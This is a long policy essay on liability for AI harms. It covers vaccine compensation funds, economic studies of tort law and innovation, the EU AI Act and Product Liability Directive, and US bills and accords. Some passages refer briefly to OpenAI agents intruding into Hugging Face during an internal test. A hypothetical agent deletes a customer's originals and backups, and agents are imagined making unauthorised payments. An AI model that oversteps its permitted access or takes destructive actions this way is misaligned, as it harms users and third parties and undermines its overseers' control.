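A developer can freeze one version of a model for testing, but a phase 3 trial often takes more than a year, and the developer will usually have replaced that version by then. A trial also needs a measure of success, such as lower blood pressure for a blood-pressure drug. No single result would show that a model that writes code, gives medical advice and operates a web browser is safe and effective. An AI tool that only reads mammograms, however, has a defined use, and the FDA already reviews such tools as medical devices.

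Some effects of general-purpose models can be measured in trials. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use a chatbot for six months and see whether their depression improved or worsened. Catastrophic risk is harder to measure. Patients mostly react to a drug independently, so a trial with 3,000 patients provides 3,000 pieces of evidence. But copies of a model share the same flaws, and an accident involving hundreds of copies at once may never occur in a test of one.

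Monitoring after release would probably transfer to AI more easily than drug trials would. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can record failures and correct the model for everyone within days, far faster than a drug company can recall pills. This would not work for open-weight models.

An injury table works when a particular harm follows an identifiable event within a short time. An AI agent that makes a payment its user did not authorise could meet that test, because logs would record what it did and when. Fraud committed with an unidentified model would not meet it, and neither would depression after months of talking to a chatbot, since many people become depressed without using one.

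Legislators could tax each paid use of a model, much as they tax each dose of vaccine. Open-weight models that people run on their own computers would escape the tax, and so would internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The rate would also be hard to set. Vaccine injuries are rare and mostly unconnected, so the cost of compensation changes fairly slowly from year to year. One AI catastrophe could cost more than the tax would raise in decades. The vaccine fund's balance of about $4.6 billion would cover less than half a percent of a $1 trillion loss.

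A fund might still help victims of a large accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider it unfair. But a fund financed by a flat tax would be a poor replacement for lawsuits, because careful and careless developers would pay the same amount. It would be safer to start with small, well-recorded losses, such as an agent's unauthorised payments, and to let the fund recover its money from negligent developers.

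## Evidence on how liability affects innovation and safety

Some vaccine makers stopped production in the 1980s because of lawsuits, which suggests that liability keeps useful products off the market. Economists have found similar cases in other industries, but also cases where liability led to more innovation.

### Why the effect can go either way

Liability works like a tax on products that injure people, so it discourages companies from developing risky products. It also gives safer products a competitive advantage. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) models both effects through a doctor's decision about whether to adopt a new medical device.

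Suppose a new device works better than the old one, a benefit worth $2,000 per patient, but raises the chance of an injury by 3 percentage points. A second new device costs $700 more than the old one and lowers the chance of an injury by 1 point. If each injury costs the doctor $100,000 in damages, lost time and reputation, the first device adds $3,000 in expected injury costs, which is more than its benefit, so the doctor rejects it. The second saves $1,000, which is more than its extra price, so the doctor buys it. If a cap on damages halves the cost of an injury, the doctor buys the first device and rejects the second, which helps the first device's inventor and hurts the second's.

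The effect on safety is also uncertain. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) explain that limiting lawsuits gives companies less reason to prevent accidents but also lowers prices, so people can afford more medicines and safety equipment. People may also take more care themselves.

### Research spending and patents

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. A company that would otherwise have spent 2 percent of sales on research would spend 2.3 percent. At very high liability costs, liability reduced research spending.

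It is hard to separate cause from effect in this comparison, because innovative companies may launch more untested products and so pay more for insurance. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) acknowledges this difficulty. He reports that industries with many patents have high liability costs relative to sales, and suspects that courts dislike novel technology. If he is right, part of the 15 percent may reflect research raising liability costs, not the reverse.

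Galasso and Luo had better evidence of cause because they could compare the same states before and after a change in the law. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or removed caps on damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses. While a cap was in force, inventors in the state applied for about 14 percent fewer patents on medical instruments, or about four fewer a year in a typical state. The fall was much larger in surgery and orthopaedics, where malpractice claims are common, than in dentistry, where they are rare. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so it is less likely that the states with caps were becoming less inventive in general.

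Federal law already protected many device makers from state claims. Galasso and Luo therefore attribute the fall mainly to doctors, who had less reason to buy devices that would protect them from malpractice claims.

The loss of these patents may not have harmed patients. The caps had no measurable effect on the most valuable fifth of patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, and some of the missing devices may have protected doctors from lawsuits more than they protected patients. Galasso and Luo cite Kessler and McClellan's 1996 study of elderly heart patients, in which limits on lawsuits cut medical spending by 5 to 9 percent without a substantial effect on deaths or complications.

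### When suppliers withdrew

Liability did far more damage to innovation when it fell on the companies that supplied materials for medical implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, failed. The FDA approved Vitek's implant in 1983, but surgeons later found that it could break apart inside patients, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial. The litigation took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million, while its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars.

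DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and several other large suppliers also left the market. After 1990, patents on implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other medical devices. That figure excludes jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. American implant makers' patents also fell relative to those of foreign makers, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' patents on polymers did not fall, so data on only the companies being sued would not have shown the decline in implant patents.

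In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability unless they helped to design or make the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the devices that were never developed cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the harm those devices might have caused.

Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. Defending a large group of lawsuits took a firm about seven years on average, and during that time it was about 40 percent less likely to ask the FDA to clear a new product of the same type. Its patenting and its applications for other types of product did not fall. New product introductions picked up again soon after the litigation ended, and devices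 introduced during or after it were safer than earlier ones.

A defective product could cause both the lawsuits and the pause in new products. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for changes in litigation that had little to do with defects. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel*, there were fewer lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits were also less likely when reports of device problems were hidden, as were 5.8 million reports that the FDA collected between 1999 and 2019 but did not publish. Both comparisons again showed fewer new products during litigation, although only 16 of the firms and 28 of the 2,089 product types were involved in such lawsuits.

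The hidden reports are also relevant to AI, because a state that collects incident reports from developers but keeps them confidential may be protecting those developers from lawsuits.

### Old aircraft

American makers of small aircraft used to face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Their annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute most of the decline to liability costs, which rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Pilots kept flying older planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent. Higher prices also increased sales of homebuilt planes, which have more accidents. The recession and high interest rates of the early 1980s probably also reduced aircraft sales.

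In 1994 Congress ended makers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cut-off to measure how the change affected owners and pilots. Manufacturers could not redesign planes they had already sold, so any change in accidents would come mostly from the people flying them. Tabarrok wrote in a 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent. Mother Jones (2013) quotes him as saying that owners and pilots retired older planes, made fewer night flights and took more precautions, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans.

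*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains that people who expect full compensation for harm have less reason to avoid it. Courts can encourage care by refusing to compensate careless victims. But courts rarely consider how often someone flies, for example, so careful people who expect compensation may still fly too much.

Tabarrok attributes much of the fall in accidents to modest decreases in flying, which are a loss to people who wanted to fly. The study also leaves out the design of new aircraft, where a maker's liability could improve safety most. Its result is most relevant to AI when the victim controls the system. A company that runs an agent can limit the agent's access, much as a pilot can decide not to fly at night, but Hugging Face had no such control over OpenAI's agents.

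### Deaths after limits on lawsuits

Rubin and Shepherd studied non-road accidental deaths as states changed their tort laws between 1981 and 2000. They estimate that the reforms were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths, or about 1,200 a year. Caps on non-financial damages and limits on product liability were associated with fewer deaths, while reforms of the collateral source rule that let courts reduce damages when insurance had already paid the victim were associated with more.

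In Rubin and Shepherd (2006), *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, the reforms were associated with about 7,500 more road deaths, whereas they were associated with fewer deaths from other accidents. Collateral source reform was associated with fewer road deaths and a higher standard of proof for punitive damages with more, the reverse of the results for other accidents. Drivers may respond to liability differently from manufacturers and doctors, but the reversals could also arise if some of the estimates reflect other differences between states. Given the road deaths, Viscusi draws too strong a conclusion when he cites the 24,000 figure as evidence that lower liability costs make people safer.

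*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) suggests that safety also depends on how the law divides liability among defendants. Accidental deaths fell after states limited joint and several liability, which can make one defendant pay another's share of the damages. Potential defendants may have taken more care, perhaps because they could no longer count on a richer one to pay. Making an AI developer pay for a bankrupt chatbot company's accidents would help the victims but could make chatbot companies less careful.

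### Whether markets and regulators already do the work

Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that lawsuits add little safety to many widely sold products. A manufacturer that sells a dangerous product loses customers when the danger becomes known, and a regulator may already require it to be careful. Victims often have insurance that covers much of their loss. Lawsuits are also expensive, and in the asbestos litigation legal costs exceeded what claimants received.

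Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that consumers often cannot judge a product's risks and that regulators miss defects. They also objected to judging product liability only by its effects on safety and cost, because the law also gives an injured person the right to hold the responsible company to account.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is strongest for a product like a car, which has informed buyers and an active regulator. It is much weaker for frontier AI in the United States, where models don't need an agency's approval. Customers who can't be held liable also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Viscusi makes that point about defective brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as the car's owner.

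Regulation can slow innovation too. Stern's 2017 study of medical devices found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device tended to wait longer than later applicants, and that published guidelines shortened the wait. Companies therefore have a reason to let a competitor go first. An approval system for AI could have the same effect if officials worked out their standards while reviewing the first model. But stricter testing can also help a new product by reassuring buyers, as Grennan and Town found for coronary stents, the tubes that hold open blocked arteries.

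### Whether AI's benefits justify lighter liability

One argument for lighter liability is that AI developers keep only part of the value they create. If they have to pay for all the harm they cause, they may abandon models that would have been good for society. Weil acknowledges that AI development may have such wider benefits but argues that subsidies are a better way to reward them.

Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits before counting any harm, and the developer would keep $1 billion of that. The expected harm is $1.5 billion, but $600 million of safeguards would reduce it to $500 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose money with or without the safeguards, so it would not release the model. If the law halved its liability, the developer would release the model without the safeguards, because it would earn $250 million that way and only $150 million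 with them, and society would gain $8.5 billion. With full liability and a $200 million subsidy, the developer would release the model with the safeguards, and society would gain $8.9 billion, ignoring the cost of raising taxes to fund the subsidy.

The example supports Weil's view that a subsidy is better than lighter liability. But it contradicts his claim that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. Without the subsidy, the developer would abandon a model whose benefits far exceed its risks.

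Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies. He calls lighter liability a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". The criticism is fair, because halving liability saves the most money for the developer expected to do the most harm. But a good subsidy requires officials who can identify which models have large wider benefits and a legislature willing to pay. If neither condition is met, lighter liability may still be better than going without a beneficial model.

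An ordinary negligence rule would work as well as the subsidy in this example. The developer would spend $600 million on safeguards, owe nothing for the remaining harm and earn $400 million. That result depends on courts knowing which safeguards to expect. The rule would also do little to stop the release of a model whose remaining harm exceeded its benefits.

### What carries over to frontier developers

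None of these studies measured how liability affects AI developers. Measuring it would be difficult because there are few frontier developers and they sell nationwide, so researchers cannot easily compare states with different laws. Courts have also decided too few cases for anyone to know how much liability the developers face.

The implant study is probably the closest comparison to AI. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers of general-purpose inputs to withdraw from markets where harm is hard to predict and many customers are small firms that could go bankrupt. They name AI and robotics as fields where this might happen. For example, a developer that sells access to its model might refuse to serve medical start-ups but keep serving everyone else.

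In Tsoy's model, a developer would instead pass the liability on through its fees. Some suppliers that stayed in the implant market did something similar, requiring customers to agree to cover their legal losses and prove they had insurance. Galasso and Luo suggest that others did not because negotiating with many small buyers cost too much and nobody could agree on how large the risk was. AI developers earn far more from each customer than DuPont earned from Vitek, so they have more reason to negotiate.

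The exemption Congress gave material suppliers would be harder to justify for AI developers, who have far more control over how their models behave than DuPont had over the implant. DuPont sold an ordinary industrial material and played no part in the implant's design.

Predictability also matters, because a company that cannot tell what courts will award has trouble deciding which precautions are worth their cost. Viscusi considers punitive damages especially harmful for this reason, and counts 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million by 2008. The punitive damages Weil proposes would also be hard to predict, because they would depend on a jury's estimate of catastrophic risk.

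Viscusi and Moore's results suggest that liability can encourage or discourage research, depending on its size. Weil's plan allows very large punitive awards, so it could discourage research, although he would reply that a developer posing risks that warrant such awards should hold back. The insurance he wants to require could replace a rare, enormous judgment with a yearly premium, but only if insurers offered cover at a stable price. Viscusi writes that during the liability crisis of the mid-1980s, insurers raised their rates and sometimes refused cover, although products had not become noticeably more dangerous.

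## European regulation and American litigation

Nearly all the evidence on liability and innovation comes from the United States, where injured people sue more readily than in most of Europe. History gives mixed support to a common account of AI law based on this difference, in which European governments write rules in advance and Americans sue after an accident. European governments banned asbestos, and lawsuits did much to drive it off the American market. But the United States also licenses nuclear reactors and approves drugs, and its drug regulator kept thalidomide off the market while several European countries allowed its sale.

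### Why Americans sue

The political scientist Robert Kagan called the American pattern "adversarial legalism" in a 2001 book, by which he meant making policy, enforcing it and settling disputes through litigation that the parties' lawyers control. He argued that Americans want protection from harm but distrust concentrated power, so they divide authority among Congress, the states and the courts, and people who cannot get a rule from an agency sue instead.

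American lawyers can also take a case for a contingency fee, which is often a third of what the client wins and nothing if the client loses. German law allows such fees only in limited circumstances, and the loser generally pays both sides' costs. Suppose a claim is worth 60,000 and costs each side 8,000 to litigate. An American with a one-third contingency fee keeps 40,000 if she wins and owes her lawyer nothing if she loses. A German keeps the full 60,000 if he wins but owes 16,000 if he loses, unless he has legal expenses insurance, as many Germans do.

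Suing is more attractive in the United States than in Germany, partly because juries decide American injury trials and can add punitive damages, which German courts do not award. Broad discovery and class actions also encourage lawsuits. Americans may also need the money more, because German public insurance pays most of an injured person's medical bills and part of their lost wages, whereas an American with poor insurance may have to sue to cover those losses.

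### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Like the American state laws, the act mostly requires companies to manage their risks and does not set a maximum failure rate.

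The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a provider to fix a problem, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

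The act also regulates high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or control electricity supplies. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before selling a system they must establish that it meets the requirements, but they can often do this themselves, so the process is much lighter than drug approval. Fines for breaking these rules can also reach 3 percent of turnover. For practices the act bans outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, the maximum is 7 percent or €35 million.

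Tran treats the AI Act as the leading example of prevention, but the EU has delayed much of it. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were not ready.

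### The directive that Europe dropped

The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim damages under national law. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. Companies as well as individuals could have brought claims under these rules.

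In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement on it. Critics had called further liability rules premature so soon after the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that dropping it would benefit large technology companies. The withdrawal left most negligence claims over AI to the national laws of the 27 member states.

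### Strict liability for software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. American courts have left open whether software is a product. The directive also treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is strictly liable if the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

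A negligence claimant may struggle to identify the precaution that would have stopped an AI agent from misbehaving. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, liability depends on what the agent did rather than how carefully the company built it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

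The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help. A court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court will presume causation if the damage is typical of an established defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all the presumptions.

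This means regulation can help victims in court. For example, the preamble says a court should presume a defect when a product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, a driver hurt by a faulty AI traffic-control system could presumably use a missing log against the system's manufacturer. Postponing the high-risk duties therefore also delays some of this help.

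A company has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Frontier AI developers may argue that nobody could have discovered a dangerous tendency before it appeared. But the test also covers the period when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can update its model would find the defence harder to use after researchers had published a way to detect the problem. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that Finland's draft law omits the defence, while Germany and most other countries with published texts keep it.

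The directive also lets victims of a product made outside the EU sue the manufacturer's importer or its authorised representative in Europe. This partly solves the problem of enforcing a judgment abroad, but a representative may have few assets. The German parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for such representatives, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

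The directive does not allow national law to cap a manufacturer's liability, so an EU country could not apply Trout's proposed limit for AI catastrophes to these claims. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that claimants have three years from learning of the damage and its cause, and normally no more than ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Even the 25-year limit would exclude many victims of a harm that takes as long to appear as asbestos disease.

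### Who can claim, and where

Only people, not companies, can have a claim of their own under the directive, although an insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the victim's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. A job applicant rejected by a biased AI system would therefore need another legal basis for a claim.

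Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt model into a product it sells, a victim can sue that company but not the model's developer. The exemption is less clear when a large company gives away an open-weight model to promote its paid services. Supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity, so the zero price alone would not exempt the company.

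The directive needs national legislation to take effect. Countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that day. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but a correction changed this to after 8 December, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. At least four of the 27 countries have adopted the new rules. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (November 2026) counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the number and date of the Lithuanian act, and Freeman and colleagues also count it.

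The delays matter because a victim generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the victim would have to rely mainly on existing national law, though the country's courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### One agent and two victims

Suppose that in 2027 a developer begins selling an AI agent that organises files. Two customers tell it to remove duplicates, and it deletes the originals and the backups too. One customer is a private person who pays €3,000 to recover family records and photographs. The other is a design company that spends €300,000 rebuilding its clients' files. The table shows their main claims in Germany and in California, using the same figures in dollars for California.

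| | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | Strict liability, with a presumed defect | Contract or negligence, with strict liability uncertain |
| Company | Contract or negligence | Contract or negligence, with strict liability uncertain |

The German customer does not have to prove that anyone was careless. An agent that deletes originals when told to delete duplicates has obviously malfunctioned, so the court should presume a defect. It should also presume causation, because lost files are what one would expect from such a defect. The developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude the claim. The customer can recover the €3,000 but probably nothing for the sentimental value of permanently lost photographs, because German law compensates emotional loss only in limited cases. If he had also used some of the files for freelance work, the directive would not cover those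 files.

The German company cannot recover damages under the directive, because it is not a natural person and used its data for work. It has a contract with the developer, and German contract law generally presumes that a party who broke its obligations was at fault unless it proves otherwise. But the contract may limit the damages, and a court would have to decide whether that limit is valid.

If the agent had instead deleted the files of a company that was not a customer, that company would have to sue for negligence. German courts have made such claims easier since a 1968 case in which a farmer's chickens died after vaccination. Once the victim shows that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer, the manufacturer must prove it was not at fault. The company would still have to prove the defect without the directive's presumptions and show that losing data counted as damage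 to its property.

In California, the private person could sue under strict product liability, but the court would first have to accept that the agent is a product and that losing files is property damage rather than a purely financial loss. Otherwise she would have to prove negligence or breach of contract. A $3,000 loss would not justify hiring a lawyer, so she might use a small claims court, where she would not have the broad discovery that makes American litigation powerful. The developer's terms might also require private arbitration and rule out class actions, and the Supreme Court generally allows companies to enforce such terms.

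With $300,000 at stake, the Californian company has more reason to seek discovery and a jury trial. Companies as well as individuals can sue under Californian product liability law, though courts may refuse to apply strict liability between large companies that negotiated the risk in a contract. A limit on damages in the company's contract with the developer would be a more immediate obstacle.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, because it is a company and the agents' known intrusion exposed data without destroying it. Even private individuals whose data had leaked would have to bring claims under data protection law instead.

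### Disclosure in a German court

Germany's new act lets a court order disclosure once a claimant has sued and made a plausible case. A developer may have to compile existing information into a new document, such as a list of every earlier report of deleted files. The duty is still narrower than American discovery, because a German court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

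At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, the German chamber of commerce warned that the draft did too little to protect trade secrets and could make products more expensive. A consumer association wanted victims to be able to demand evidence before suing. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little need for this, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). He expected companies to hand over voluntarily any documents that would persuade a claimant not to bring a hopeless case. That is plausible when the documents clear the company, but when they do not, the victim has to risk paying both sides' costs before seeing them.

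Parliament later made concessions to both sides. Courts can now order disclosure from people and bodies outside the lawsuit, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities. To protect trade secrets, a court-appointed expert can examine source code or training data without at first showing it to the opposing party. This could work well for frontier models, since a claimant could have a developer's safety tests checked without revealing the details to a competitor.

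### How far the contrast holds

California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for frontier developers, so the contrast between European regulation and American litigation no longer describes who writes those rules. California's main duties took effect before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Europe still has the stronger regulator, because the Commission can remove a model from the market and impose far larger fines. However, Europe's main duties for high-risk uses will not apply before December 2027.

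European liability law is stronger than American law in some cases. For example, a private person whose files an AI agent destroys has a clearer claim under the directive than under Californian law. The two systems differ more in how many victims claim and how much the company pays. Suppose a faulty agent costs 50,000 people €400 each, or €20 million in total. In Germany, an approved consumer association can bring a collective action, but people have to register to receive compensation. If one in twenty does, the developer pays €1 million. An American class action could include everyone who didn't opt out, and a lawyer working for a share of the damages would have good reason to bring it. But if the developer's terms required individual arbitration, the developer might pay even less than in Germany.

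The gap in collective claims is narrowing. Every EU country must now have a collective procedure for consumers, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). But a 2026 revision of the EU's corporate sustainability directive removed the requirement that countries let victims sue companies for failing to guard against human rights abuses, as Rühl (2026) describes in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*. She argues that countries should provide such claims anyway. The removal of this requirement and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive suggest that Europe is more willing to make companies pay for defective products than to let victims sue over careless conduct in general.

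That leaves a gap in the control of catastrophic risk. If an AI agent shut down hospitals, the directive could cover injured patients, but not the losses of the hospitals or of businesses that had to close. Even unlimited liability to the patients would not make a developer with few assets careful enough. Europe therefore depends heavily on the Commission to prevent the largest losses, while the United States depends on state officials, private lawsuits, and developers' voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

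## What AI companies and their opponents have asked for

Congress is considering how much of the current US mix of state rules, lawsuits and voluntary promises to replace. AI companies have argued for different policy tools at different times, leading some to suspect that they favour whichever one is not yet in place.

### From licences to SB 1047

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a strict form of ex ante regulation. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, suggested giving people a federal right to sue. Altman replied that he thought existing laws already allowed people to sue.

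That September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed using both regulation and liability. Their plan, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting, and let victims sue.

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The attorney general would have enforced these duties, and accident victims would have gained no new claim for damages.

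An early version of SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before anyone was hurt. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power and rely on deterrence. Developers would choose their own precautions, and the state would hold them responsible if a catastrophe happened. The quality of a developer's safety plan would help decide whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that the field was too new for officials to prescribe precautions. But the bill already let each developer write its own plan, so the main dispute was whether the state could punish a bad plan before it led to harm. Anthropic's approach would have been least effective at deterring a developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway.

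Legislators accepted much of the request. They dropped a proposed state agency and mostly limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still seek a court order earlier. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Safety groups including Encode sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered his own AI company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

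### Liability bills and the fight over state law

Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025, before the legislature had passed it. The same month, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal liability bill. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, endorsed the bill, as did Fairplay, a children's advocacy group.

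The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, opposes letting private lawyers enforce AI laws through what it calls "vigilante actions". It argues that state officials can already act against fraudulent or deceptive uses of AI. That is a reasonable argument against suits by lawyers hunting for technical violations, but it does little for an injured person who needs compensation. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for more work on combining different approaches to liability for AI agents.

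The White House focused on removing state rules. A December 2025 executive order directed the commerce secretary to identify state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also sought to withhold some federal money from states with such laws, as Mondaq's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* explains. An executive order cannot displace state law the way an act of Congress can, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a framework for federal legislation.

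Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also wanted one national law, but her draft of the same month included broad liability for developers. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026) notes that the 291-page draft combines a federal right to sue with yearly outside audits for bias. The draft's liability headings closely match those in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*.

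Blackburn's draft would help victims who cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. They would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. A company that substantially modified an AI product or intentionally misused it would be liable as if it were the developer. If that company and the developer both contributed to the harm, the victim could recover full damages from either.

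The draft would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can stop a customer from suing the provider, but it cannot bind a third party such as Hugging Face.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed national regulation in their draft Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In exchange, the draft would override some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three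 year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft as inadequate in its *STATEMENT* (2026), while Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements.

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-wrote, also requires audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order restricting a model's development, release or internal use. This power therefore covers tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the secretary would first have to find "an imminent catastrophic risk", and that attack probably did not pose one, so the audits and incident reports would have been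 more likely to help.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Under their plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* adds that officials might be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and that states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks. Victims' ability to sue under state law would depend on how broadly Congress worded the limit on state enforcement.

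President Trump said existing powers were adequate and preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists its commitments as internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. The White House called the accord "morally binding". Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

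### Two bills on harm by AI agents

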